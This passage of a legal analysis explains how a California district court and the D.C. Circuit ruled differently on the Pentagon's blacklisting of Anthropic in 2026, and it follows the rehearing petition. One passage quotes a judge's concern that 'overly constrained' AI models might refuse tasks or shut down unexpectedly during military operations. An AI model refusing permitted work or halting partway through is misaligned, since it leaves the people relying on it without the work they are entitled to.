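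Lin relied on a decision about fair procedure the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors, as a Chinese military company. The appeals court held that the Pentagon should first have told Hesai why, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Lin saw no good reason to give an American company less protection.

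At the hearing, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Lin cited this as a warning about where the government's argument could lead.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued it. She ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on one claim because they had taken only interim steps against Claude. Four other agencies had done nothing to carry out the directive, and she ruled for them on every claim. She had delayed the first injunction for seven days but refused to delay the permanent one.

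### The September ruling in Washington

Less than a month later, Katsas and Rao upheld the section 4713 designation over Henderson's dissent. The September opinion in *Anthropic* opens by listing all sixteen outside filers and their lawyers, including the Catholic scholars and Joel Thayer. The list is a formality, so it does not show whether any of the three judges relied on a brief.

Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. The majority saw weighing the risks of a new technology as part of the defense secretary's job. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal to lift the two restrictions. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained"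 models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

If Katsas meant that Claude's training might make it refuse a task, that concern is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot shut down a model it has delivered.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not to its speech. The groups that had argued free speech in Washington therefore lost on causation, where the timing of Hegseth's ultimatum had always helped the government.

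The judges considered whether Hegseth had acted lawfully before denying Anthropic's petitions, so they had apparently accepted that they could review the designation at this stage. Both the trade associations and Anthropic had argued for this, so the associations can't be credited with winning that point.

The four associations disliked the rest of the decision. Within a week, one of them, CCIA, called the ruling "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and said that the ruling widened the range of conduct that could count as a supply chain risk. In April the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation had warned the court against reading section 4713 broadly.

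The result is closer to Thayer's argument that a supplier's control over important technology can be a risk even if the supplier means no harm. It doesn't show that the one brief on the government's side was more persuasive than the fifteen against it, because the government's own lawyers were defending the same designation, and two of the three judges had seemed to favor them in May.

According to Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic*, Henderson dissented because Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The word "not" is probably missing, because a judge who thought Anthropic met the definition would have agreed with the majority on a central question. Henderson had also said in May that she saw no evidence of malice. She could have agreed that Anthropic met the definition and dissented on procedure, but the summary gives the definition as her reason.

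### Why both rulings can stand

Neither court has to follow the other. Both must follow the Supreme Court, but Lin must also follow the Ninth Circuit, while the Washington judges must follow their own full court. As Jones Walker explained in April, the Washington case was not an appeal from Lin's ruling.

The most obvious legal difference is that section 3252 refers to "an adversary" and section 4713 refers to "any person." A court can hold that Anthropic is not an adversary without deciding whether section 4713 applies to it.

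The courts were also judging different actions. Lin reviewed the presidential directive, the Hegseth directive and a designation. She treated their combined breadth as evidence of punishment, because a fear of sabotage in military systems could not explain a ban that covered housing regulators and contractors' private business. The Washington judges reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks more like a customer's decision about what to buy.

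That difference affects the constitutional test. Suppose a city stops hiring a caterer who criticized the mayor. A court would weigh the caterer's right to speak against the city's interests as a customer. If the city also forbids its other suppliers to eat at the caterer's restaurant, it is no longer acting as a customer. Lin decided that the government had likewise gone beyond acting as a customer, so she refused to give it the extra freedom a customer has. She added that Anthropic would have won under the more lenient test too.

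The evidence also differed between the two courts. Lin relied on Anthropic's sworn statements about how its models work, which the government did not rebut. She was reviewing a decision the Pentagon had made in a few days in early March. By September the Washington judges were also considering the Pentagon's June decision on whether to change course, and that second look made it harder to call the Pentagon's position rushed.

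Both courts said they owed the government deference on security. Lin found that even "maximum deference" could not justify a designation made without an articulable reason to suspect sabotage. She quoted a 2010 Supreme Court decision, which said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The Washington majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude was a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

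These differences do not fully resolve the conflict. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so it is hard to believe that he meant one to punish Anthropic's speech and the other only to respond to its contract position. The government could have had mixed motives, and the two courts may have disagreed about how strong each one was. But they reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted.

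### The litigation in late 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny reported. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's judgment and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals court. Anthropic warned that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

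Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, the former security officials and the Catholic theologians filed again, urging the full court to take the case. They said Anthropic's position strengthened the country's lead in AI and was consistent with Catholic teaching. Outside briefs may help more at this stage than they did in April, because a court can grant a rehearing if a case raises a question of exceptional importance, and interest from many kinds of people is some evidence of that. However, a wish to follow Catholic teaching is not a legal reason to rehear a case.

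Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the court turned down similar requests. A rehearing would also not guarantee a different result.

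The government separately appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the Washington judges ruled. They have now ruled, but Lin has also replaced the temporary injunction with a permanent one, so the Ninth Circuit may have little left to decide in that appeal. To overturn the August judgment, the government would have to file a new appeal with the Ninth Circuit. If that court ruled for Anthropic, two federal appeals courts could disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to take the case.

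The Pentagon may stop using Claude before the court case ends. Its chief information officer had allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended about three weeks before the Washington ruling. If the department kept to that timetable, a victory on rehearing would clear Anthropic's name and let it compete for new work, but would not preserve its old business with the department.

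The Pentagon's break with Anthropic may not have been complete. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. She thought it odd that the government would want help from a company it had called an intolerable risk.
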